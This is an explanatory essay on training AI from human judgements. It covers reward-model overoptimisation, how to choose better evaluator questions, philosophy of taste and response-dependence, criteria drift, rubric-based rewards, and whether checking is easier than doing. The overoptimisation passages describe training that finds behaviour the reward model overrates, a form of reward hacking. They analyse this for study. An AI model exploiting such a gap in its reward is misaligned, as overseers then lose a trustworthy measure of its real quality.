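A paddle that moves at random loses almost every point, so early clips would contain plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but probably little about how good it is to score. The goals "return every ball" and "win the game" fit such clips about equally well. The difference starts to matter only when the policy can return the ball reliably, and by then nobody was judging its play. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model then has to estimate the reward in situations where it has no feedback, and may overestimate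 it.

This is worse than Goodman's puzzle in one respect. In Goodman's puzzle, the competing hypotheses make different predictions only after a certain date, which arrives regardless of what anyone believes about emeralds. A learning algorithm searches for behaviour that the reward model scores highly, so training tends to find behaviour that the reward model overestimates.

Collecting judgements throughout training can correct this. An evaluator who compares an endless volley with a winning shot can choose the winning shot, and the reward model can learn the difference. The 2017 paper concludes that feedback should be "intertwined" with reinforcement learning rather than collected all at once.

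### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where doing so improves the behaviour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" and trained smaller reward models on its choices between answers. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and scored them with the large one.

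One way they did this was best-of-*n* sampling, where a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold-standard score followed

score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where the score starts at zero, α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and *d* measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original policy. More precisely, *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n*, this divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

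For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. When *d* reaches 4, the score has fallen to 0.8, although the smaller reward model's own score has kept rising. The researchers found a similar rise and fall with reinforcement learning, but the formula has ln *d* in place of *d* inside the bracket.

The best-of-*n* formula, which was chosen based on results for up to 1,000 answers, later correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes it much more convincing than a curve fitted only to existing results.

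Random errors in the reward model can't fully explain the fall. If its score were the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both followed bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of any increase in the score would be real. Optimisation would improve the answers less than it appeared to, but it wouldn't make them worse. Gao and colleagues think the fall mostly comes from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model might keep rewarding them even when extra length no longer helps.

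More comparisons improved the results and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not. For Hopper, 900 comparisons were enough, probably because its reward model's input was 14 numbers about a body instead of written text.

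The researchers also estimated the benefit of collecting new judgements during training. If the policy covers the same distance in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β*d* ln *k*. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

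Another possible remedy is to penalise the policy for moving too far from where it started. In their experiments, this worked like stopping training early. It limited the damage but did not improve the score at any given distance from the starting policy. Training a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging the results.

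### How much more judgements help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far optimisation should go for a given number of comparisons. They concluded that the possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that the optimiser may use. Whichever of ln *M* and *K* is smaller limits the gain. If *K* is smaller, the judgements contain information that the policy isn't using. If ln *M* is smaller, more optimisation can't bring any further real improvement and may cause harm.

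The logarithm comes from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is drawn independently from a bell curve. A set of *M* comparisons includes at most 2*M* different answers, so the judgements can't identify anything better than the best of those. The expected quality of the best of many draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. For best-of-*n* sampling, this suggests that *n* should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

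To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. They then used the smaller models to pick from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the best gain each model achieved.

The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the judge made no errors. Taken literally, it means that 500 times as many comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%, although the fitted curves also included a constant that could change this figure. The pattern still held, though less closely, when random errors changed a third of the judge's choices.

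The evidence is better for slow growth than for this exact formula. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, and the square root fitted clearly better only for the larger models with an error-free judge. The theory also treats each answer's quality as independent of the others'. Hopper could learn from 900 judgements mainly because similar movements deserve similar rewards, and the theory leaves this out. Aouad and colleagues did not use human judges or train a policy, and they name both as next steps.

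### Asking better questions

If more answers of the same kind add so little, it makes sense to choose the questions carefully. Suppose the four goals in the table of backflip goals are equally likely. Comparing the backflip with lying on the floor gives no information, because the answer would be the same under all four goals. Comparing it with an upright hop gives 0.81 bits on average, because three goals lead to one answer and the fourth leads to the other. Comparing it with the forward somersault gives one bit, because the goals split evenly. Picking pairs on which several reward models disagree, as Hopper's software did, is a rough substitute for this calculation.

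*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method meant to identify what people have failed to convey to a robot arm and ask them about it. The method starts with demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee might always keep it upright but pass a laptop at various distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy watching the cup. The demonstrations look the same either way, because their probability in the paper's model depends on how much a feature matters multiplied by how much attention the person pays to it, and the product is zero if either is zero.

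The software first uses a language model to remove features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. It then looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady if they are controlling it. It decides how much variation counts as a lot by running simulations in which each feature either matters or doesn't. The robot then names the feature that varied and asks for more demonstrations.

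Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature that was unclear, their extra demonstrations improved its choices by about 2% of the range between the best and worst movements available. When they got no explanation, or only watched the robot's current behaviour, the extra demonstrations made its choices slightly worse. But the robot always named the right feature, which it would not do in practice, and the learning algorithm gave that feature more weight only when people had received an explanation.

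A second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. Its system keeps what it has learned about features that people demonstrated clearly, discards its conclusions about the unclear ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then calculates which pair of movements would be most informative to compare. The chosen pairs tend to differ in the unclear features, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns them. The system can also ask the person to concentrate on those features.

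In simulations, this way of choosing questions did 13.0% better than standard question selection after five comparisons, on average across 20 set-ups. The biggest advantage was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one set-up. In a study with 12 people, choosing questions this way and explaining them both helped, and they worked best together. Participants found explained comparisons easier to answer, but did not clearly prefer them overall. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

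The simulations support that participant's doubt. When only one feature was unclear, explanations helped at first, but the results later got worse. Someone who attends only to the distance from the laptop can convey that further away is better, but not how much spilled coffee to accept for an extra ten centimetres. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again once the unclear feature is settled, though they have not tested when to do so.

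Both systems also start from a list of features, and mistakes about which features are unclear carry over into the questions. The experiments used short lists with exact definitions, such as the horizontal distance to the laptop. The researchers note that software can learn features or get them from a language model. Either approach would matter for an evaluator who can see that one backflip is more elegant than another but can't say why, because these systems can aim a question only at a feature already on the list.

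## Whether judgement reports a standard or creates it

Methods for asking evaluators better questions assume that the evaluator already has a goal to convey. Sometimes there is clearly a fact to report. A newly hatched chick is male or female whatever the sexer decides, and dissection shows whether the sexer was right. The simulator's numbers show how far Hopper turned, so an evaluator who calls 300 degrees a full rotation has made a mistake.

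It is less clear whether judgements of elegance report a standard or create one. If everyone who watched a backflip carefully found it elegant, it is hard to see what measurement could prove them all wrong. Perhaps the backflip is elegant because they judge it to be.

The classic version of this question is in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether the things are pious because the gods love them. Either way, the gods might love every pious thing and nothing else, so a complete list of what they love would not show which is true. For the backflip, the question is whether evaluators prefer a clip because it is more elegant, or whether it is more elegant because they prefer it.

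Whether judgement reports a standard or creates it affects what counts as a mistake, even though a reward model could predict every choice correctly without anyone knowing which it does. Christiano and colleagues assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time. If two evaluators disagree about rotation, one of them is wrong and somebody can find out which, but if they disagree about elegance, possibly neither is wrong. A reward model that averages their answers about elegance may then learn a standard that nobody holds.

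### Concepts that depend on a response

The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Roughly, a concept F is response-dependent if its correct use follows a rule of this form:

something is F if and only if it would produce response R in judges S under conditions C.

"Nauseating" is an easy case, since nothing could be nauseating if it never made anyone feel sick. Colour is more disputed. On this kind of account, to be red is to look red to people with normal sight in daylight.

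The rule has no content until somebody specifies which judges and conditions count. If the judges are whoever gets it right and the conditions are whatever lets them, the rule holds for everything, including the sex of chicks. A useful version for elegant backflips might specify people who have watched many somersaults, can see the whole movement, are paying attention and have no stake in the result.

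Crispin Wright used the Euthyphro question in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) and related papers to separate judgements that track a fact from judgements that determine it. He set four conditions for judgements that determine a fact. People must be able to know by reflection alone that good judges' verdicts will be true. They must be able to describe the judges and the conditions in substantial terms. Whether somebody meets that description must not depend on the facts in dispute. There must also be no better explanation of why the verdicts always match the truth than that the verdicts determine it.

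Chick sexing fails Wright's test because nobody could know by reflection alone that professionals are over 98% accurate. Elegance might pass, but the third condition is a problem, because we would have to know which backflips are elegant before we could find the judges if good judges need "an eye for elegance".

Philip Pettit argued in *Realism and Response-Dependence* (1991) that a concept can depend on people's responses even if those responses don't create the property it refers to. People learn to use "red" for things that look red to them, but the word refers to a property that surfaces have even in the dark. When two people disagree, they look for something that interfered, such as bad light, and discount the response it affected. Elegance could work the same way. People might be reacting to a pattern in the movement, perhaps its smoothness, which a reward model could then find in the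 numbers for Hopper's body and motors. The pattern would exist even if nobody watched, though people would then have had no reason to name it.

Johnston himself came to doubt that ordinary concepts such as colour are response-dependent. People say that a tomato looks red because it is red, and this seems to be a real explanation. If being red just meant looking red to suitable people, the tomato's being red would explain very little. Defenders of response-dependence reply that dispositions often explain things, as when a glass breaks because it was fragile. The same dispute arises over whether evaluators preferred a clip because it was elegant.

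The rule must also specify the time at which people's judgements count. If tastes changed so that people found thrashing elegant, last year's graceful backflip would become clumsy unless the rule referred to tastes at a particular time. Once a reward model stops learning, that time is fixed, because the model keeps scoring by the tastes its evaluators had when they trained it.

### Hume's good judges

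In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume tried to say which judges of beauty count. He thought that beauty belongs to people's feelings, but that some judgements of it are plainly better than others, because certain qualities in objects are naturally fitted to please and some people are better at detecting them.

He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes of iron. The bystanders laugh at both. When the cask is empty, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

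The key proves that the two men tasted something others had missed, but not that a trace of leather makes wine worse. Someone who enjoyed the flavour could point to the same key. The story is therefore closer to chick sexing than to judging elegance. Measurements of Hopper's joints could similarly prove an evaluator right that a backflip was jerky, but they couldn't show that jerkiness makes a backflip worse.

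Hume called the "joint verdict" of good critics the true standard of taste. A good critic, in his account, has good sense and delicate perception, has practised, has compared many works, and is free of prejudice.

Hume's critics have long objected that this is circular. If people recognise good critics by their liking for good works, and good works by the approval of good critics, they cannot identify either without first identifying the other. Hume answered that whether someone has good sense or is free of prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about using ordinary evidence. Peter Kivy defended this answer in *Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle* (1967), at least for good sense, delicacy and lack of prejudice, which people also show outside the arts. The answer is harder to defend for practice and comparison, since a critic presumably has to practise on works worth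 comparing.

Hume also pointed to works that outlast fashion, such as Homer's, which readers in Paris and London still admired two thousand years after readers in Athens and Rome had. This is a good reply in Homer's case, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose evaluators for a new robot this week.

This circularity also occurs in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 people to judge a language model's answers, chosen partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Other judges, hired later without this screening, agreed with one another about as often as the original group did. The screening therefore probably did not create the agreement, though both groups worked from instructions that the researchers had written.

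Hume accepted that even good critics sometimes disagree without anyone being at fault, for example when their temperaments or cultures differ. A reader might love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, and it would be pointless to ask which preference was correct.

### Obscenity and the written test

In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court applied a standard that he said he might never manage to define. An Ohio court had fined Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager, $2,500 for showing Louis Malle's film *The Lovers*. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three, but no majority agreed on the reason. Stewart thought the state could punish only "hard-core pornography". He said "I know it when I see it", and that this film was not an example.

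Even if Stewart could tell whether a film was obscene by watching it, a cinema manager had to decide whether to show it before any justice had seen it. The problem grew after 1967, when the Court began overturning convictions whenever at least five justices, each using his own test, thought the material was not obscene. The Court gave no rule in these cases, and Justice William Brennan counted 31 of them by 1973. Anyone who wanted to predict the next result had to infer a pattern from the earlier ones, much as a reward model does, but from far fewer judgements.

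In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Court adopted a written test by five votes to four. A work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex.
- It depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
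- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The law must define the conduct it covers in a list that publishers can read, so this requirement works like an ordinary rule. But jurors still have to recognise what is patently offensive, much as gymnastics judges apply fixed deductions but must decide how serious a fault is.

The condition about the average person is close to Johnston's formula, because it specifies a judge, a response and the conditions. The Court also let jurors apply their own community's standards instead of national ones. Two juries could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same film without either being mistaken, which could not happen if they were judging the film's length.

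The Court still set limits on jurors' judgement. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the justices watched the film *Carnal Knowledge* and overturned a conviction for showing it, saying that juries did not have "unbridled discretion" over what was patently offensive. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), they held that jurors must judge a work's value by asking what a reasonable person would find, because value does not vary with how many local people accept it. In effect, the law treats offensiveness as partly a matter of local response, but value as something a whole town could be wrong about.

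The written test still required recognition, but it divided one question into several and specified whose response matters for each. This also lets an appeal court identify what a jury got wrong.

### Criteria drift

People who check the output of language models often write their own test, whereas jurors apply one that somebody else wrote. The people checking may also change their test while they are using it, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls "criteria drift".

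They studied nine people who had built products with language models, including engineers, consultants and startup executives. A language model had read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or things from each, and written a sentence about each one. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of automatic checks for these answers.

They used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria that they could edit, delete or add to. They then marked individual answers as good or bad. Meanwhile, the tool wrote several versions of a check for each criterion, some in code and some as instructions to a language model, and kept the version that best matched their marks.

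Shankar and colleagues describe a "catch-22" in which participants needed criteria to mark the answers but needed to mark answers to find their criteria. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns.

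Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as "#Nike" and sometimes wrote just "Nike", and had to work out whether the second was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Two others both had a criterion against hashtags but meant different things by it. One wanted the model to ignore Nike if it appeared only as a hashtag, while the other wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both the same kind of code, which looked for the "#" character and suited only one of them.

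When asked whether the finished checks matched their marks, participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7, with answers from 1 to 6. The researchers think the ratings were low mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine people, eight of whom did the same task. None had worked with these tweets before, and an editor who had checked thousands of similar answers might have needed fewer changes to the criteria. The study is much better evidence that people commonly start judging before they know what they want.

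### Discovery, invention or adaptation

The changes could have happened for different reasons. The person who thought about "#Nike" may have discovered what their standard already implied for a case they had never considered, or they may have had no view and invented one on the spot. The two who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have lowered their standard to something the model could usually meet.

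Shankar and colleagues lean towards adaptation for some of the changes, saying that people reinterpreted criteria to fit the model's behaviour. But these changes could also be discovery. Someone might realise that an answer with two proper nouns and one ordinary noun is still useful, and that they only ever cared about usefulness. One of the two people who relaxed the rule also said twice that they had marked an answer as bad, without believing it was, to be consistent with their earlier marks. That person's earlier judgements had become a standard.

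In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raised this doubt using material from 2024. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received help from such professionals. Participants read a request to a language model, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three answers and could revise the criteria or add new ones. Five language models did the same task.

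The experts stated many criteria before they saw an answer. Dietitians set numerical limits for sugar and fibre, and teachers specified the steps of a solution. This counts against the idea that criteria emerge only from judging, at least for people who know a subject well.

Seeing the answers still changed the criteria they wrote. The dietitians had no criteria about whether an answer was understandable before they saw the answers, but added an average of 4.2 afterwards. Both groups of experts also began asking for good formatting. After seeing an answer that opened by telling the user that a cereal was a poor choice, one dietitian added a criterion that answers should do this straight away. The experts, the lay participants and the language models all tended to add criteria describing features of the answers they had seen.

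Some additions look more like discovery. A dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. The dietitian also wanted to exclude ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so they were probably applying an existing standard to a case they hadn't thought to mention.

Szymanski and colleagues compare the remaining changes to overfitting, where a machine-learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They ask how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular answers shown. Their study can't settle this, because everyone in a given field saw the same three answers. If different groups saw different answers, similar criteria across the groups would favour discovery as the explanation, while criteria that varied with the answers seen would favour adaptation.

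People can also adapt to the evaluator they are trying to instruct. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) had 15 practitioners refine criteria for a language model that judged other models' output. Some made the criteria more specific or more general, but some changed their own judgements. If the person and the model agree at the end, it may be partly because the person's judgements changed.

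### Preferences that people construct

Psychologists have better evidence that judging can create a preference. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

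Of 173 students, 127 asked a higher price for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. If they had simply been reporting how much they valued each bet, they would have asked more for the one they chose. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out their preferences when asked, and that how they are asked affects the result.

People can judge consistently even if they create their standard while judging. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with higher numbers offered between 57% and 107% more, depending on the product, yet nearly all the students valued a cordless keyboard above a cordless trackball. Later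 experiments found much weaker effects, so the size of the effect is doubtful. But the result illustrates why a good fit to the Bradley-Terry formula would not show that an evaluator had a standard before the first comparison.

An experiment by Christopher Hsee (1996) fits better with the view that judgement reports an existing standard. People who saw only one second-hand music dictionary offered an average of $24 if it had 10,000 entries and looked new, and $20 if it had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another one. People probably already wanted a useful dictionary, and the comparison taught them how to judge which one was more useful.

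The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that this is the general pattern. He thought that people's early choices are erratic but that they discover stable preferences with practice and incentives. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption in a mathematical model. In one example, a film viewer tries several genres before finding out that they like thrillers most, while a recommendation system tries to infer their taste from their choices.

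In the model, the viewer has a fixed true reward function and gradually gets better at choosing by it. If the observer knows only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option to recommend but can't always learn how much better it is than the others. Recovering those amounts requires the stronger assumption that the viewer's own estimates approach the truth and that their choices follow a known pattern of randomness. These results don't show whether real people have a fixed reward function. If someone's taste for thrillers developed from watching many of them, there was no true value at the start for an observer to infer.

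Some judgements report a preference the evaluator already has, such as preferring a robot that lands a jump to one that falls on its head. People more plausibly construct a preference when they weigh things they have never had to weigh before, such as a slightly higher jump against a slightly smoother landing.

### Rubrics as partial definitions

A rubric is a written list of criteria that an evaluator uses to score a result. It is usually a partial definition, in which the author states what they can and leaves the rest to the evaluator's understanding of each criterion.

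Rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, became a popular way to train language models on tasks with no answer key. For its health benchmark *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 doctors write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained models on scores from such lists. Their best result on HealthBench was more than a quarter higher than the result from training on a single overall rating.

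A language model turns a rubric into a reward by checking an answer against one criterion at a time. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives a critical criterion a weight of 5, a major one 3 and a minor one 1. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that fails only the major one scores (5 + 1) / 9, or 0.67.

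Experts' time is expensive, so Tkachenko and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics. It drafts five for each task, and the software picks the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The language model then looks for omissions in the chosen rubric. One way it does this is to write an answer that is deliberately bad or that meets every criterion, and have a reviewer find what is still wrong with it. Finally, the software deletes misleading criteria.

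With these rubrics, they trained a model with nine billion parameters on 1,204 health questions. They then scored its answers to 500 other questions against doctors' own criteria. It did 20.5% better than before training and 4.5% better than the same model trained with the best competing method.

The generated rubrics agreed with the experts' rubrics less well than this might suggest. The researchers ranked eight models' answers to each task by each rubric, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. Two experts' rubrics might not agree perfectly either, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from faults in the generated rubrics.

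The software keeps criteria that the stronger model meets more often, and deletes any that the weaker one meets more often by over ten percentage points. This repeats Hume's circle, since it resembles choosing critics because they like the works one already admires. If the weaker model were better at something, such as keeping answers short, the software could delete the criterion that showed it. Tkachenko and colleagues say that the weaker model is unlikely to give the better answer if the two models are chosen carefully. They still recommend that experts review every rubric, because quality in these fields depends on "expert taste".

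### What a list of criteria misses

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared rubrics with overall judgements. A language model wrote a rubric for each request before anyone saw an answer. A second model then scored answers both by marking each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and by giving the whole answer a mark out of ten. Short programs also checked requirements such as word limits exactly.

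They first tested these scores on a benchmark of answers whose correct ranking was known, then as rewards for training a small language model. That model scored 50.4 on a writing benchmark before training.

| Reward | Ranking answers | Writing after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 77.0 | 57.9 |
| Overall mark alone | 80.0 | 53.2 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 84.7 | 58.4 |
| Both, with exact checks | 85.1 | 59.3 |

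The overall mark ranked answers better than the rubric did, especially on factual accuracy, precise instructions and safety. Weng and colleagues argue that criteria scored separately miss how the parts of an answer work together. A rubric for an elegant backflip might list height, a straight body and a soft landing, and a robot could get full marks despite an ugly pause between them. Adding up weights also assumes that an answer can make up for a serious fault by meeting enough other criteria, which people often wouldn't accept. However, combining the two scores worked much better than using either alone, so the rubric added information that the overall mark missed.

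Training with the rubric gave better results on writing. Perhaps the judge gave most of the model's attempts similar overall marks, which would leave the model little to learn from, while the rubric scores still differed. The team had designed the criteria to distinguish between attempts, but did not test whether this explained the result. The writing benchmark also scores answers against criteria written for each request, so a model trained on something similar may have an advantage.

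The team also trained the same model with an existing reward model that had learned from preference comparisons and used no written criteria. The trained model scored 58.7 on writing, slightly higher than with the rubric, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 57.1 to 56.1. With the rubric, that score rose to 64.7. The model therefore learned roughly as much about good writing from comparisons as from the rubric, but much less about meeting explicit requirements. This fits what Ashktorab and colleagues heard from practitioners, who preferred scoring against criteria when they wanted clarity and control, and comparing pairs when the criteria were subtle or subjective.

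This experiment compared two ways of using a language model's judgement. No person gave the overall marks, so the results can't show how much of a human expert's taste a rubric leaves out.

Some omissions from a rubric become visible only when people see different attempts at the task. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets alone. A sensible rubric would check that the column exists, the totals are right and the other sheets have not changed. One attempt uses formulas, so the totals update when someone edits the figures. Another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. Both get full marks, although the person who asked would almost certainly prefer the formulas.

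The RubricCraft system writes rubrics and repairs them by checking them against actual attempts. On 259 spreadsheet tasks, its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong results, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a language model wrote from the request and the original workbook. The comparison was uneven, because RubricCraft was also given the differences between the original workbook and the correct one. Repairing the rubrics after a single attempt made no difference to the grading, so most of the advantage probably came from how the system first wrote them.

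Repairs based on attempts by three different models are more informative about drift. Software agents audited 19 of them and judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. On 11 of the tasks, disagreement between the attempts and the rubric helped the agents find that the supposedly correct workbook was wrong. But one of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. The agents could tell this adaptation from a discovery because they could check the spreadsheet's cells, whereas for a criterion such as elegance they could only have checked it against more judgements.

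## Judging what one cannot do

None of the people who taught Hopper to backflip could have controlled its joints to perform one, and many gymnastics coaches can no longer do a somersault. So people can, at least sometimes, use their judgement to train a learner beyond their own ability. The argument that this holds more generally has three premises: judging is easier than doing, people's judgements are reliable enough, and search or training can turn those judgements into better performance.

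Suppose a learner makes 100 attempts whose quality follows a bell curve, and an evaluator keeps the one that looks best. An evaluator who never made mistakes would, on average, keep an attempt 2.5 standard deviations above the learner's mean. If the evaluator's impressions correlated only 0.5 with real quality, the attempt they kept would still be, on average, 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 89% of the attempts. The learner can then practise what worked and make another 100 attempts.

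The evaluator's own skill doesn't appear in this calculation. It matters only if it affects how well they judge.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Paul Christiano, who worked on the backflip paper with Jan Leike, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every area of research and development. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that evaluation is easier than generation and called this "a very general principle". He was mainly concerned with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, and he hoped that AI systems could do much of this research and people could check it. He also pointed out that comparing two smartphones is much easier than building one, and that reviewing a scientific paper takes far less time than doing the research.

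Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. NP includes every problem in P. Most computer scientists believe it also includes problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, though nobody has proved this. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible.

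John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that checking a solution is not generally easier than finding one, and that NP gives a misleading impression. A problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so examples from NP make checking look easy. His counterexample was the problem of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone who has learned a little programming can do this, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

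Defenders of the principle reply that nobody has to check every possible program. Someone who wants a program that stops can reject any they can't understand and ask for another. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand at least six inches high doesn't need an instrument precise enough to judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches, because they can ask for a higher one. This is a good reply when the learner can produce a clear success. It is less helpful if the best solutions are among those people can't understand, since the evaluator would reject them too.

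The analogy with NP is also weak because NP requires an exact test of success, and people have no such test for a good refrigerator. If they did, a computer could run it on every refrigerator in the shop and pick the best, so choosing would be as easy as checking. The theory therefore provides little evidence either way about judgements that people can't write down.

Wentworth's everyday examples involve faults that buyers don't think to look for. A portable air conditioner with one hose blows air out of the room, so warm air leaks in to replace it. Someone standing in front of it feels a cold draught and may never learn how much better a model with two hoses would have worked. An engineer could explain the fault in a minute, but a buyer who doesn't know about it has no reason to ask.

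This example doesn't refute Christiano's claim, because building an air conditioner is still much harder than noticing that it has only one hose. But it shows that checking can be easier than doing and still be too hard for the person who has to check, so the claim may not be enough. Christiano and Leike are mostly thinking of research and products that people can test or use, where a bad result often becomes obvious. Wentworth is more worried about properties that nobody has thought to test, such as whether a plan for making an AI system safe has an unnoticed flaw.

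Whether people can judge what they cannot do probably depends on the task, even within one field. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives clear cases where checking is easier than doing, such as Sudoku puzzles and websites that take engineers years to build but minutes to try out. A backflip is another such case. Wei also notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

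### Whether judges need to be able to do the skill

Even if judging a skill is easier than performing it, someone who has never performed it may judge it badly. *Judging Performance in Gymnastics* (Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas, 2012) tested this by comparing 23 licensed gymnastics judges with 23 sports students. None of the judges had ever been able to do a handspring on the vault, while all of the students could do one but had never judged gymnastics.

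Everyone marked videos of the same 20 handsprings on a scale from 0 to 8. The students' marks were about one point lower, but the two groups put the handsprings in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of .87. For a method that uses only comparisons, like Hopper's, only the order matters.

The groups seem to have reached similar rankings in different ways. Nine measurements, such as speed at take-off and body position on landing, explained 68% of the variation in the judges' marks, after correcting for the number of measurements. They explained only 41% of the variation in the students' marks, which could have been due to chance. The students' marks were more closely related to how much the whole movement resembled a reference handspring. This difference is tentative, with nine measurements and only 20 handsprings, but it makes sense because judges are supposed to look for particular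 faults under the official guidelines.

Everyone in Heinen and colleagues' study could do the vault or judge it, so we can't tell from the results how much either kind of experience helped. The study also had no independent score for each handspring, so the two groups could have agreed because both were right or because both made the same mistakes.

An experiment that Alexandra Pizzera published the same year did have an independent score. Fifty-eight judges marked 31 gymnasts performing an element on the balance beam, and Pizzera compared their marks with a reference score based on slow-motion video and expert ratings. Pizzera (2015), in *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating*, reports that judges who could do the element themselves were significantly more accurate, and that this ability explained 26% of the variation in the judging scores. That corresponds to a correlation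 of about .5, which is large for this kind of research. The length of time someone had judged, watched or generally practised gymnastics did not improve the prediction.

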